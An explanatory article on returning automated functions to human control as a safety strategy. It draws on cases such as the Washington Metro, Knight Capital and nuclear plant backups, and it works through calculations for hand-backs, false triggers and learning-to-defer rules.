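# Returning automated functions to human control as a safety strategy

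## What does it mean to return an automated function to human control?

Returning an automated function to human control is a safety strategy in which people take back a task from a machine that has become too risky to trust with it. The Washington Metro does this on icy days. A computer normally starts and stops its trains, but when the rails are slippery, the control centre alerts the operator in the cab, who then has to drive by hand. Metro staff acted out this routine for reporters in WTOP's *How do Metro trains transition from manual to automatic modes?* (2024).

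A function here is one task within a system that a machine or a person can perform, such as braking a train or approving a payment. Reversion means returning a function to people after a machine has been performing it. The change may last seconds or years, or it may be permanent.

An automated function can be returned to human control only if a person could perform it in the time available. The word "returning" assumes that people once did the work, and so does the usual definition of automation. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) takes that definition from a 1997 paper, which describes automation as a machine carrying out a function that a human used to carry out. Read literally, this wrongly implies that any automated function could be handed back. Certain military aircraft are so unstable that only a computer can correct them fast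 enough. No pilot ever did that work, and the aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, give a civilian example: software that balances the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds, faster than people can physically act.

The proposal combines ideas from human factors research, process safety and recent work on AI governance, and has no single founding text. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, provides most of the vocabulary and the experiments on people taking over from machines. Process safety, the discipline of preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases in industrial plants, contributes the practice of deciding in advance what a system should do when part of it fails. In AI governance, the newest of the three fields, Sharma and Pursiainen draw on the European Union's AI Act, standards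 from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and research into crises. They conclude that AI in critical infrastructure should work only within set bounds, with people keeping the high-consequence decisions. The Act itself is less strict, since it requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems but does not forbid fully automated operation.

### Ten levels and four stages

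Engineers long assumed that the division of work between people and machines should be settled once, at the design stage. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) reproduces the classic guide, a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues drew up in 1951. According to the list, people are better at improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment, while machines are better at speed, force, repetitive work and doing many things at once. Critics have objected since the 1960s that such a list ignores the setting in which the work happens. The Metro's rule for slippery rails illustrates the objection, since it treats automation as the better driver on dry rails but the worse one on ice. Reversion is part of a later approach, in which a function can pass between people and machines as conditions change.

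It can also change hands by degrees. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation between fully manual and fully automatic work. Their own table ran to three pages. Most later writers use the short version from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which comes to this:

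| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides whether to follow it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion after a fixed delay | Can veto it during the delay |
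| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program selects the event for reporting | Learns what the program selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most because the machine goes from waiting for a person's approval to acting unless a person objects in time. At level 6, an absent supervisor therefore has the same effect as one who agrees.

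A reversion is a move down this scale. For example, a company whose software approves payments at level 7 could lower the software to level 5, where a clerk has to approve each payment before it goes out. The company could also choose level 4, an advisory mode in which the software recommends and the clerk decides and acts. Both changes are partial reversions because the final decision returns to the clerk while the software still collects and analyses the data.

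A single number does not show which part of the work has moved. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a function into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each with its own range from fully manual to fully automatic. A radar display, for example, might gather and analyse information with a high level of automation while the operator decides and acts manually. The split also shows that a reversion that sounds complete may return only a little of the work to the operator. According to the transit authority WMATA's 2024 presentation *Rail Operations and Safety Update*, a Metro operator who switches to manual takes over only accelerating and braking, while the equipment that keeps trains apart and limits their speed works as before.

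Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A person who takes back a function after years of watching a machine perform it does not return to the old job, because the old job included doing the task every day. They therefore evaluate any level of automation first by its effects on people's workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of errors. These criteria are not limited to increases in automation, so a manager considering a reduction has reason to apply them too.

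Some computer scientists reject the scale altogether. They argue that a single line from manual to automatic implies that more automation always means less human control, whereas a good design can increase both. If they are right, reversion is only one way to give people more control, and it is sometimes a clumsy one.

### How long a reversion lasts

The shortest form is the hand-back, in which the machine passes control to a person during operation. For example, an automated car that can no longer detect the lane markings prompts its driver to steer. In the takeover that follows, the driver must notice the request, understand the traffic and act.

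Under a rule for certain conditions, people keep control for as long as those conditions last. The Metro's operators drive by hand until the rails are safe again, then ask for permission to go back to automatic. The organisation has agreed beforehand on a trigger, an observable condition that starts the reversion, so nobody has to debate the decision each time it snows.

In a standing reversion, an organisation decides to have people perform a function until further notice, which can be years. The Washington Metro prohibited automatic operation in 2009, as *Automatic Train Control Violations* (2024) by its safety regulator, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), records. It finished restoring automatic operation across the network only in June 2025, according to METRO Magazine's *WMATA launches Automatic Train Operation on the Blue, Orange, and Silver Lines* (2025).

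The longest form is a permanent reservation, which leaves a function with people for good. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that the trade-offs in a crisis call for political, legal and ethical accountability, and they propose something close to a permanent reservation for disasters and large infrastructure failures. People would set the goals, safety limits and escalation thresholds, and the AI would work within them. This counts as a reversion only if software previously made those trade-offs, so a utility that had always left them to its managers would not be reverting.

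### How much returns

Sometimes a human has to take back every automated function at once. Huang, Lv and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation*, give the example of an automated car whose power supply unit fails, disabling the electronics. The driver must then take over the entire driving task immediately.

Sometimes only the decision returns to a person. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend this arrangement for restoring service after an outage. The system can work out what to reconnect, but a person must approve the plan before it proceeds. Adding this approval step is a partial reversion if the software previously acted alone. However, the step may not give the person real control. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid points out that a judge who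 gets a sentencing recommendation from a computer can check it against case law and training, which do not depend on the computer. Someone whose only information comes from the system has nothing to check against and may end up clicking "OK" on whatever appears, in which case the machine still makes the decision.

Huang and colleagues worked out a third possibility, for cars whose automation has weakened without failing, as when glare or rain impairs the detection of obstacles. Control then moves to the driver in proportion to the risk. The software predicts where the car will be half a second later and scores the danger of its drifting sideways:

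$$r = e^{-d^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the predicted position to the nearest edge of the area in which it is safe to drive, and $\sigma$ is half the width of the car. The score is 1 at the edge and about 0.37 half a car's width from it, and the software counts it as zero beyond a set margin. A second score, for collisions with other vehicles, depends on the gap between the cars and the speed at which it is closing. As the assessed risk rises, the software lowers the limit on the automation's steering and speed inputs. The vehicle responds to the sum of the automation's and the driver's inputs, so the driver has to supply whatever the automation no longer does. In the team's experiments, the driver's input made up for the weakened automation and kept the car safe. The scheme needs a driver who is already paying attention, because limiting the automation does not help if nobody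 supplies the missing input.

Sheridan and Verplank distinguished between sharing and trading control. A person and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade it when they work on the task at different times, as in a hand-back. De Winter and colleagues point out that a driver can do both at once, sharing the steering with an assistant that nudges the wheel while trading control of the speed with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front. Warnings and recommendations do not count as sharing, because the person still makes the decision and carries it out alone.

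Researchers disagree about whether trading or sharing control works better. De Winter and colleagues debated the question in front of their students for ten years and published both sides. The argument for sharing is that trading turns drivers into supervisors who lose track of the road, and perhaps lose their skill, yet must take over when the automation reaches its limits. With shared control, a steering wheel that pushes gently against the hands keeps drivers involved and lets them feel an error as it begins. The argument against sharing is that it improves performance only slightly over manual driving, as de Winter observed in 2011. Defenders reply that sharing is meant to keep the driver able to catch the automation's mistakes, not to improve performance. De Winter and colleagues ultimately agree that trading works better in simple environments and sharing in moderately complex ones.

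That agreement is based more on reasoning than on measurement. The paper cites a review of 129 experiments on how fast drivers take over under traded control, but it identifies only a few articles that directly compare trading and sharing. Someone designing a reversion for a motorway, where driving is fairly simple, can draw on the takeover experiments, but there is still little data comparing the two approaches on city streets.

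### Who starts it

A machine can start a reversion by requesting help or in response to something it measures. De Winter and colleagues mention vehicles that change mode according to their location, and vehicles that return to manual control when they detect that the driver is distracted, to draw the driver back into the task. A machine can also start a reversion by failing without warning. In what Merat and Louw call a silent failure, the automation stops steering, no warning sounds, and the driver becomes responsible for steering without knowing it.

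Tiffani Jenkins, a senior vice president at the Metro, told WTOP that operators may also switch to manual if they feel uneasy about conditions, and that "that's not an unsafe thing to do". But switching from manual to automatic requires permission. This difference makes sense if the organisation considers unnecessary manual driving a less serious mistake than unjustified automatic driving.

Management can start a standing reversion, as the Metro's did in 2009. A regulator can also order one, or it can control the return to automation, as the safety commission (WMSC) did in Washington. The Metro could not run passenger trains automatically on its Green and Yellow Lines until the commission issued a letter of concurrence in May 2025. The commission's inspectors continued to monitor automatic operation afterwards. For WMSC's *Single Tracking Automatic Train Operation Inspection* (2025), an inspector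 reviewed an hour of radio recordings and train-movement data from a day in August when a fault had forced trains in both directions onto one track.

The question of who starts a reversion rests on a distinction that Merat and Louw take from earlier work, between responsibility, which is what a person or machine has to answer for, and authority, which is what each may do. A person or machine can have one without the other. Merat and Louw ask whether an automated car that is working properly should give control to an impaired driver who demands it. They also suggest that people should have less authority to take over the longer the machine has been in charge, since attention fades and tiredness sets in. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of the human as the final safeguard. If a long period of automation is a reason to refuse a driver's request to take over, it is equally a reason to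 doubt that the driver can take over safely when the machine hands over control.

### Four arrangements that resemble reversion

A safe stop brings a system to a condition in which it does little harm without anyone operating it. Unlike a reversion, it leaves nobody performing the function. McDermid describes two kinds of safe stop. Some systems can switch off, like the stock exchange computers that suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Others have to keep working until they reach what engineers call a minimum risk state. A car may need a few tens of seconds to slow down and pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port, unless it can hold its position and wait for a crew to arrive. McDermid considers this second kind the hardest to assure, because the automation has to keep working safely after part of it has failed.

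Systems often combine reversion to human control with a safe stop, which is used if the person does not respond. A system with fewer people at the controls relies more on the stop. *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Washington officials have advanced a plan that could let computers fully control one subway line, as they already do in Honolulu. Such a train has no operator on board ready to take over.

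Switching to a simpler controller transfers the function from one machine to another. Engineers pair a capable controller, whose behaviour they cannot fully check, with a simpler one that they can. A monitor switches to the simpler controller if the capable one strays outside agreed limits. For example, a warehouse robot steered by a neural network might fall back on a short fixed program that slows down and keeps its distance from everything. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 ISO report that covers a related practice, placing non-AI safety functions around AI-controlled equipment. For functions too fast for people to perform, such as balancing the grid, a simpler controller may be the only fallback that keeps the function going.

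A system that has required human approval from the start can look identical to a partial reversion on any given day. Sharma and Pursiainen separate systems with a human "on the loop", who supervises and may interrupt, from systems with a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision. Moving a function from the first arrangement to the second is a reversion, whereas requiring approval from the start is not. The difference matters because staff who have approved every decision since the first day have kept in practice. After a reversion, the organisation has to rely on its manual reserve (the staff, skill, tools and procedures with which people could perform the function without the machine), which may have shrunk.

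Never automating is the simplest of the four. New York's subway is much older than train automation, and a press article that BLET, a railway workers' union, reposted after Washington's 2009 crash said drivers ran New York's trains by hand on all but one line. Those drivers had never lost control to automation, so nothing had been returned to them. Under the cliff-edge principle, people should likewise keep control of a task until a machine can take over all of it. The principle therefore concerns a decision that comes before any reversion.

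### The Navy's throttles

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker in the Singapore Strait, and ten of its sailors died. A crew member had transferred the steering to another station by mistake. In the confusion, the lee helmsman, who sets the ship's speed, tried to slow down on a touchscreen. The controls for the two propellers were not linked, so only one propeller slowed, and the ship swung faster towards the tanker. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the design of the touchscreen controls had made such errors more likely, partly because the screen "deprived the lee helmsman of tactile feedback". The Navy had been planning to replace its older controls with screens. After the collision, it decided to fit physical throttle levers to its destroyers, starting with USS Ramage in the summer of 2020, according to Task &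 Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers*.

This is not a reversion by the definition above, though it looks like a retreat from automation after a fatal accident. With either the touchscreen or the levers, a sailor chooses the thrust for each propeller and machinery carries out the order. No function passes from machine to crew, so the level of automation on the ten-level scale stays the same. The screens also remain in use beside the levers.

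The Navy's plan changes how much the crew can see and feel. Anyone on the bridge can see from two levers at different angles that the propellers have different orders. A mechanical lock can also join the levers so that they move together, which helps keep the propellers matched. The plan gives sailors better control of their ship's speed without taking any work away from a computer. Critics of the single scale from manual to automatic say the scale leaves out this possibility.

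## Why would returning control to people make a system safer?

Safety engineering has four arguments for returning control to people. People cope better than automation with situations the designers did not foresee. People and machines tend to fail in different cases. People also work more slowly, which limits how far an error spreads. Finally, a component should not stay in control while nobody understands its fault.

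The strength of each argument depends on whether the person replaces the machine and works alone, or takes over the decisions while the machine keeps running as a check. The difference between these arrangements can be large, as a worked example below shows.

### Situations the designers did not foresee

Much of the automation in aircraft and power plants follows if-then rules that engineers wrote in advance. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019), such systems often improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in new ones, because they can only follow those rules. In 2007, for example, a software fault cut off navigation, fuel subsystems and some communications on eight F-22 fighter jets as they crossed the International Date Line.

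The best-known case for human judgment is from 1983, when a Soviet satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. He reported a malfunction to his superiors, and he was right. Under a rule of passing on every high-confidence alert, Soviet leaders would have received a false report of an attack.

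Petrov's decision is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He relied on what he called a "funny feeling", and another officer who thought an attack equally likely could have reported one. A single correct decision also doesn't show how often people get such decisions right. Moreover, a machine still did the detecting and Petrov checked its warning, so his case supports keeping a person involved in the decision more than it supports returning the whole function to people.

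People have an advantage in unforeseen situations only if they know something relevant that the machine does not, and a situation that is new to the machine may also be new to them. The crew of Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed everyone aboard, had manual control. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the crew did not understand how the aircraft's automated systems would respond, and took actions they would probably have avoided otherwise. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft even though the crews had final authority.

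The argument also fits rule-based automation best. A system that learns from data does not depend on fixed, hand-written rules, so anyone who says that people handle novelty better needs evidence about that system.

### Failing in different cases

A person can make a system safer without being better than the machine, provided that the two make mistakes in different cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person errs once in 100 cases. If the machine stays on as an alarm and catches 90% of those errors, one error in 1,000 cases gets through. If the alarm misses many of the same cases as the person and catches only half of the errors, one in 200 gets through. If the organisation switches the machine off, one in 100 gets through. The benefit of keeping the alarm therefore depends on its accuracy in the cases that the person gets wrong, rather than its overall accuracy.

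Those two accuracies can differ widely in breast screening. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* tested an AI system on past examinations from Norway's screening programme. The 10% of examinations that the AI scored as riskiest contained 93% of the cancers found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which were found after a negative screen.

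Some interval cancers were not visible at screening, which explains part of that gap. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 41% had been true negatives. The study's AI correctly located 35% of the 46.

A common-cause failure occurs when several systems fail for the same reason. In a classic 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of an anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They ran a million random tests on every version. Six versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of the tests. Yet versions failed together substantially more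 often than they would have if their errors had been independent, and in some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen because people who work separately on a hard problem tend to make mistakes in the same places.

A person and a machine differ more than two programs do, so they should share fewer errors. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), a protocol from the Santander AI Lab, goes further, arguing that AI systems fail together under novel conditions and calling human roles a "non-correlated resilience layer". But the protocol does not measure whether a person would fail in the same cases, because the correlation term in its scoring formula counts dependent automated systems.

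Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, did measure it. They gave 3,957 questions to people and to AI models, on tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by an AI agent. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the human one. Against Anthropic's Sonnet model, the results were as follows:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
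|---|---|---|
| **People right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **People wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The person and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the roughly 13% expected if their errors had been independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two different models. Pairing a model with a person is therefore better than pairing it with a second model, but people and models still tend to be wrong on the same questions.

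According to the table, replacing the model with people would have corrected its answers on 12.7% of the questions but introduced errors on 15.5%, a net loss. Using both would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%, but only if someone could always pick the right answer when either the people or the model gave it.

No one has built a system that reliably chooses the better of a person's answer and a model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 configurations that chose between the two answers based on how confident the person and the model were. Even with the best selection rule for each configuration, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two sources alone. An earlier paper, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found even less room for improvement. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items,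 and combining their answers raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. Both teams recruited their raters online, so experienced operators might do better at their own jobs.

Human errors also become more like the machine's once people see its answers. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, the groups in Shi and colleagues' study were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time when shown three candidate answers from Sonnet. This was not a controlled comparison, but *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial that points the same way. Physicians who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in AI. People can also influence the machine's answers. In another trial, when a model answered after the clinician, its answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses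 in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when it answered first.

Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the model's, and hospitals to test clinicians and the model on the same cases before adopting it. In their invented example, the clinician errs in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would err in 0.71% of cases, but the hospital finds that both err in 1.5%, about twice as many. They suggest rejecting a model if the rate of shared errors is more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

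Showing that a pair passes this test takes a lot of data. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few organisations that rely on people and machines making different mistakes are likely to have checked that many cases.

Designers can try to reduce the overlap through how they train the AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI help can leave a person worse off than working alone, depending partly on how much the AI's information repeats what the person already knows. It recommends training AI systems to predict what people miss, which is what a machine kept on as an alarm needs to do after control returns to people.

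### The pace of human work

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software with a configuration error that reactivated old code. The system lost $440 million in the 45 minutes before staff stopped it. Clerks entering orders by hand could hardly have lost so much so quickly. Horowitz and colleagues describe the underlying condition as tight coupling, in which one action directly causes the next, leaving people little time or opportunity to step in. Returning a step to a person restores some of that time.

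Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, express the expected loss from each decision as a product of three factors:

$$L = f \times h(A) \times s$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss, $f$ is the chance that the system fails, and $s$ is the average loss when harm occurs. The chance that a failure causes harm is $h(A)$, where $A$ is the automation level, from 0 to 1. Under their assumptions, $h(A)$ equals the chance that someone or something acts on a faulty output, so an organisation can lower it with approval steps, faster error detection and a quick way to stop the system.

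Reversion mainly lowers the middle factor, because a person can stop a faulty output before it takes effect. A slower pace may also reduce the loss, since fewer bad orders go out before somebody notices. But reversion may raise the chance of failure, because the person who takes over makes errors too.

Srivastava and Sah leave out that last effect by assuming that the level of automation does not change the failure rate. This is reasonable if a person reviews the outputs of the same software, but not if the person replaces the software. They concede that the assumption may fail for a different reason, since heavy automation may have discouraged Knight Capital from testing its software properly.

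In their example, a lender uses software to decide 1,000 applications a month. The software fails on 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human oversight, 85% of failures cause harm, and the expected loss is $1,275,000 a month. If reviewers catch 85% of the failures, the expected loss falls to $225,000.

Suppose clerks replace the software and nobody checks their work. Every error they make goes through, so they have to err on fewer than 2.55% of applications (85% of 3%) to do better than the unsupervised software. Srivastava and Sah give no error rate for clerks.

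The only evidence for the framework is the Knight Capital case and assumed numbers, and Srivastava and Sah leave empirical validation to future work. They assume that Knight could have lost at most $500 million and that a failure had a 90% chance of causing harm, then use the actual loss of $440 million to calculate a 98% chance of failure. A single loss cannot show how likely failure was, because Knight would have lost the same amount that day whether such failures were common or extremely rare.

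The estimates for alternatives at Knight do not clearly support human control either. The expected loss falls to about $74 million with assumed figures for stronger oversight, but to $45 million with assumed figures for better software testing.

Slowness can also cause harm, because a person who delays bad actions delays good ones too. That delay is usually acceptable in lending but may not be in a nuclear reactor emergency. The formula leaves out the harm from acting correctly but too late, unless the analyst treats lateness as a failure.

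### Faults that nobody understands yet

When a machine malfunctions and nobody knows why, its record is a poor guide to its future behavior, because engineers cannot predict which conditions will bring the fault back or how bad the result will be. The cautious response is to return control to people until engineers can make those predictions. Switching to an identical backup does not solve the problem, because it may have the same defect.

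The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems at nuclear plants, warns that engineers cannot fully test these systems unless the design is relatively simple, so a hidden defect could disable every redundant copy at once. The commission therefore asks for separate controls in the main control room, of a different kind from the digital system, so that operators can start the most important safety functions by hand, including controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core. It also asks for separate displays, so that operators do not depend on the faulty system for information. A plant may propose another approach if it is equally safe.

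This argument supports taking authority away from the machine, but not necessarily giving it to a person. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran a pair of programs and compared the results. On the Airbus A310, a large enough disagreement disconnected the automatic control of the flaps and slats, and backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land. On the railways around Gothenburg, Sweden, a disagreement turned the signals red, which stopped trains safely. The NRC likewise accepts an automatic backup for many functions, as long as it is unlikely to share the defect.

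### The credit engineers give to human action

The main objection to reversion comes from safety engineering, where engineers rank protections in a hierarchy of controls. They prefer to remove a hazard, then to contain it with physical barriers or automatic devices, and only then to rely on people following procedures. Returning a function to a person moves it towards the weaker end of that hierarchy.

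*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, a conference paper for process safety engineers, explains the low ranking. A relief valve opens on its own, but an alarm protects a plant only if the operator responds correctly. The issue also arose when the NRC revised its fire protection rules, because many nuclear plants were relying on operators to act by hand instead of installing fire barriers or separating equipment.

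Process engineers conventionally assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces a risk about tenfold, which means that the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives this as the typical failure rate for a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and continued monitoring of all three, a figure "not better than" one in 100 may be achievable. The guidance is therefore less strict than the many people who treat a tenfold reduction as the most that anyone may claim.

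HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* also allows a company to claim more than the usual tenfold reduction. The alarm and the operator then count together as a safety instrumented system, the category that covers automatic shutdown equipment, and must meet the standard for it.

Companies apply the convention differently. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some give alarms no credit, while others allow a hundredfold reduction. Even the usual assumption that operators succeed 90% of the time may be generous. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure that success rate.

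The tenfold figure applies to a person responding to an alarm, usually as one protection among several. HSE's guidance on operator response excludes tasks in which the operator's own error would start the accident, so it gives no reliability figure for someone who takes over a function and performs it all day.

The hierarchy also assumes that the automatic protection works as designed. An automatic shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands is a hundred times more reliable than an operator who fails once in ten. But if the system develops an unexplained fault, its old failure rate no longer applies, and the operator may be the safer choice until engineers find the cause, although a relief valve might be safer than either.

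Returning a function to a person makes the system safer only if that person would handle the situation better than the machine, given the information and time available. An operator who could do better with ten minutes and separate instruments may not do so with ten seconds and only the faulty system's display.

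## When should a function be handed back?

A machine should hand a function back if the person is still the safer choice after allowing for the risk of the changeover, which can fail even when the person is good at the task. In *AI Challenges in Emergency Control Design*, Harel describes such a failure on the supertanker Torrey Canyon in 1967. The captain realised that the ship was too close to a reef off Cornwall, and the crew tried to take over from the autopilot. They mistakenly selected an unfamiliar mode, meant only for maintenance, that disconnected the rudder from the wheel. The ship ran aground carrying 119,000 tons of crude oil.

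### The basic comparison

Let $q_{machine}$ be the chance that the machine makes a harmful error in the present situation, and $q_{person}$ the chance that the person does so once in control. Let $h$ be the chance that the hand-back itself fails, for example because the person misses the request. Suppose that a failed hand-back always causes harm, and that the harm is the same whoever causes it. The person's side then goes wrong either because the hand-back fails, or because it succeeds and the person makes an error. The machine should hand back when

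$$h + (1-h)\,q_{person} < q_{machine}$$

Take an automated shuttle bus with a driver on board. With invented numbers, the comparison comes out like this:

| Situation | $q_{machine}$ | $h$ | $q_{person}$ | Person's total | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, prepared driver | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0298 | Person |
| Fog, unprepared driver | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.109 | Machine |
| Clear weather, prepared driver | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0298 | Machine |

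The two drivers in fog drive equally well, and only the changeover differs. In this example, the hand-back is no longer worthwhile once $h$ exceeds about 0.04. Above 0.05, it would be the worse choice even if the driver never made an error.

If the harms differ, each chance must be multiplied by the harm that follows. Suppose the bus pulls over when the driver does not respond, and stopping this way does a tenth of the harm of a crash. The unprepared driver's total falls from 0.109 to 0.019, so handing back becomes the better choice again. A safe stop can therefore make hand-backs worthwhile even when the person is not always ready.

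A standing reversion needs a different calculation, because the changeover happens only once and the person then works in all conditions. If there is fog on 2% of trips, the machine's average chance of a harmful error is about 0.002 per trip. A driver whose chance is 0.01 in any weather would cause five times as many. The bus company should therefore return driving to a person only in fog, unless it has a reason to distrust the machine in clear weather too.

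### What false triggers cost

The bus cannot observe its own chance of error, so it needs a trigger, such as a sensor reading that indicates poor visibility. Sometimes the trigger will start a hand-back in clear weather. With the prepared driver, a correct hand-back lowers the chance of harm by 0.0202 (from 0.05 to 0.0298), while a needless one raises it by 0.0288 (from 0.001 to 0.0298). If $p$ is the share of hand-backs that are correct, the gains and losses balance when

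$$0.0202\,p = 0.0288\,(1-p)$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.59. At least 59% of hand-backs must be correct, or the bus would be safer without the trigger.

That is hard to achieve when the dangerous condition is rare. Suppose the sensor detects 95% of fog and gives a false alarm on 5% of clear trips. It sounds accurate, but with fog on only 2% of trips, just 28% of its hand-backs are correct. The effect on the bus's overall safety is as follows:

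| Arrangement | Chance of a harmful error per trip |
|---|---|
| Machine drives every trip | 0.0020 |
| Hand-back in fog, perfect sensor | 0.0016 |
| Hand-back, 95% of fog detected, 1% false alarms | 0.0019 |
| Hand-back, 95% of fog detected, 5% false alarms | 0.0030 |
| Person drives every trip | 0.0100 |

With 5% false alarms, the sensor makes the bus about 50% more dangerous than it would be without hand-backs. The company would have to reduce false alarms to about 1.4% of clear trips to eliminate this added danger.

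*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a general method for such calculations and applies it to detecting failures. An analyst needs the rates at which the person and the automation each miss failures and raise false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and the frequency of failures. The bus example shows that this frequency, which is easy to overlook, can reverse the answer.

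False triggers also cause harm that the table leaves out. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) describes the "cry-wolf" effect, in which people respond less to an alert as its false alarms become more frequent. In another experiment, an aid prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than one prone to misses. A bus driver who has learned to ignore the alert has a higher $h$. If needless requests raised $h$ from 0.02 to 0.05, even the hand-backs in real fog would do more harm than good.

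### The reject option and learning to defer

Since the 1950s, computer scientists have studied a similar choice in programs that classify things and may reject a case, passing it on instead of answering. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for doing this. The program estimates the probability of each possible answer and rejects the case if the highest is below a threshold. If the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, the threshold is $1-c$. With the prepared driver's total of 0.0298 as the penalty for rejection, the bus should hand back control whenever it is less than about 97% confident of driving safely.

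Because $c$ is the same for every case, this rule ignores what the person is good at. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on tumours without pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the program should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues call their alternative "learning to defer", because the program learns from the person's record which cases to pass on. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every case. In their experiments, deferring made the whole system more accurate or fairer, although they simulated the decision-makers because real data were hard to get.

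Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the best rule exactly for the case in which all errors are equally bad. The program should defer when

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P(M=Y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is what the program knows about the case, $Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the person's answer. The left side is the chance that the program's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the person is right. Mozannar and Sontag also allow for an extra penalty for asking the person. The rule for hand-backs fits this form because the person's total equals $q_{person} + h(1-q_{person})$, where the second term, the added risk from the changeover, is the penalty for asking.

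They also show why engineers should not always train the program first and decide afterwards when it should defer. In their example, the expert is perfect on one group of cases, and a simple program that tries to learn both groups does badly on both. A program trained together with its deferral rule can defer on the expert's group and learn the other group well. This improves the combined results of the program and the expert, but if nobody is available to take the deferred cases, the program has to handle cases it never learned.

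Recent work has questioned the assumption that the person's reliability stays constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared was 83% in the early morning but 72% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues therefore let the person's chance of being right depend on the time $t$:

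$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P_t(M_t=Y \mid x)$$

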